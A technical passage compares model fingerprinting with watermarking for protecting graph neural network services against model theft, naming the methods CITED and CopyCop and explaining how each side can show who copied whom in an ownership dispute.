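A fingerprint is a better choice than a watermark if the model is already on sale, if customers cannot accept any loss of accuracy, or if the main threat is a customer who trains a surrogate. Ordinary queries rarely contain a watermark's trigger, but they reveal the target's decisions on difficult nodes. For a service that returns labels on one fixed citation graph, CITED has the best results among these methods. For an inductive service that returns embeddings, CopyCop is safer because it still works when the stolen model has been disguised.

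A watermark is better when the owner has to identify which customer leaked a copy, since each customer's copy can carry a different message. It is also better when many honest competitors train on the same public graph, because their models may resemble the owner's without being copied, but would contain the owner's random secret only by chance.

A watermark can also show who copied whom. A fingerprint measures similarity, which is symmetric, so a thief could accuse the owner with the same test. The owner would then need dated evidence, such as a registered hash of the original weights. With a registered watermark, the owner's secret should appear in both models, while a mark that the thief added later should appear only in the copy. This works only if the watermark survived the theft, so an owner who can accept the loss of accuracy should embed one and then fingerprint the finished model.
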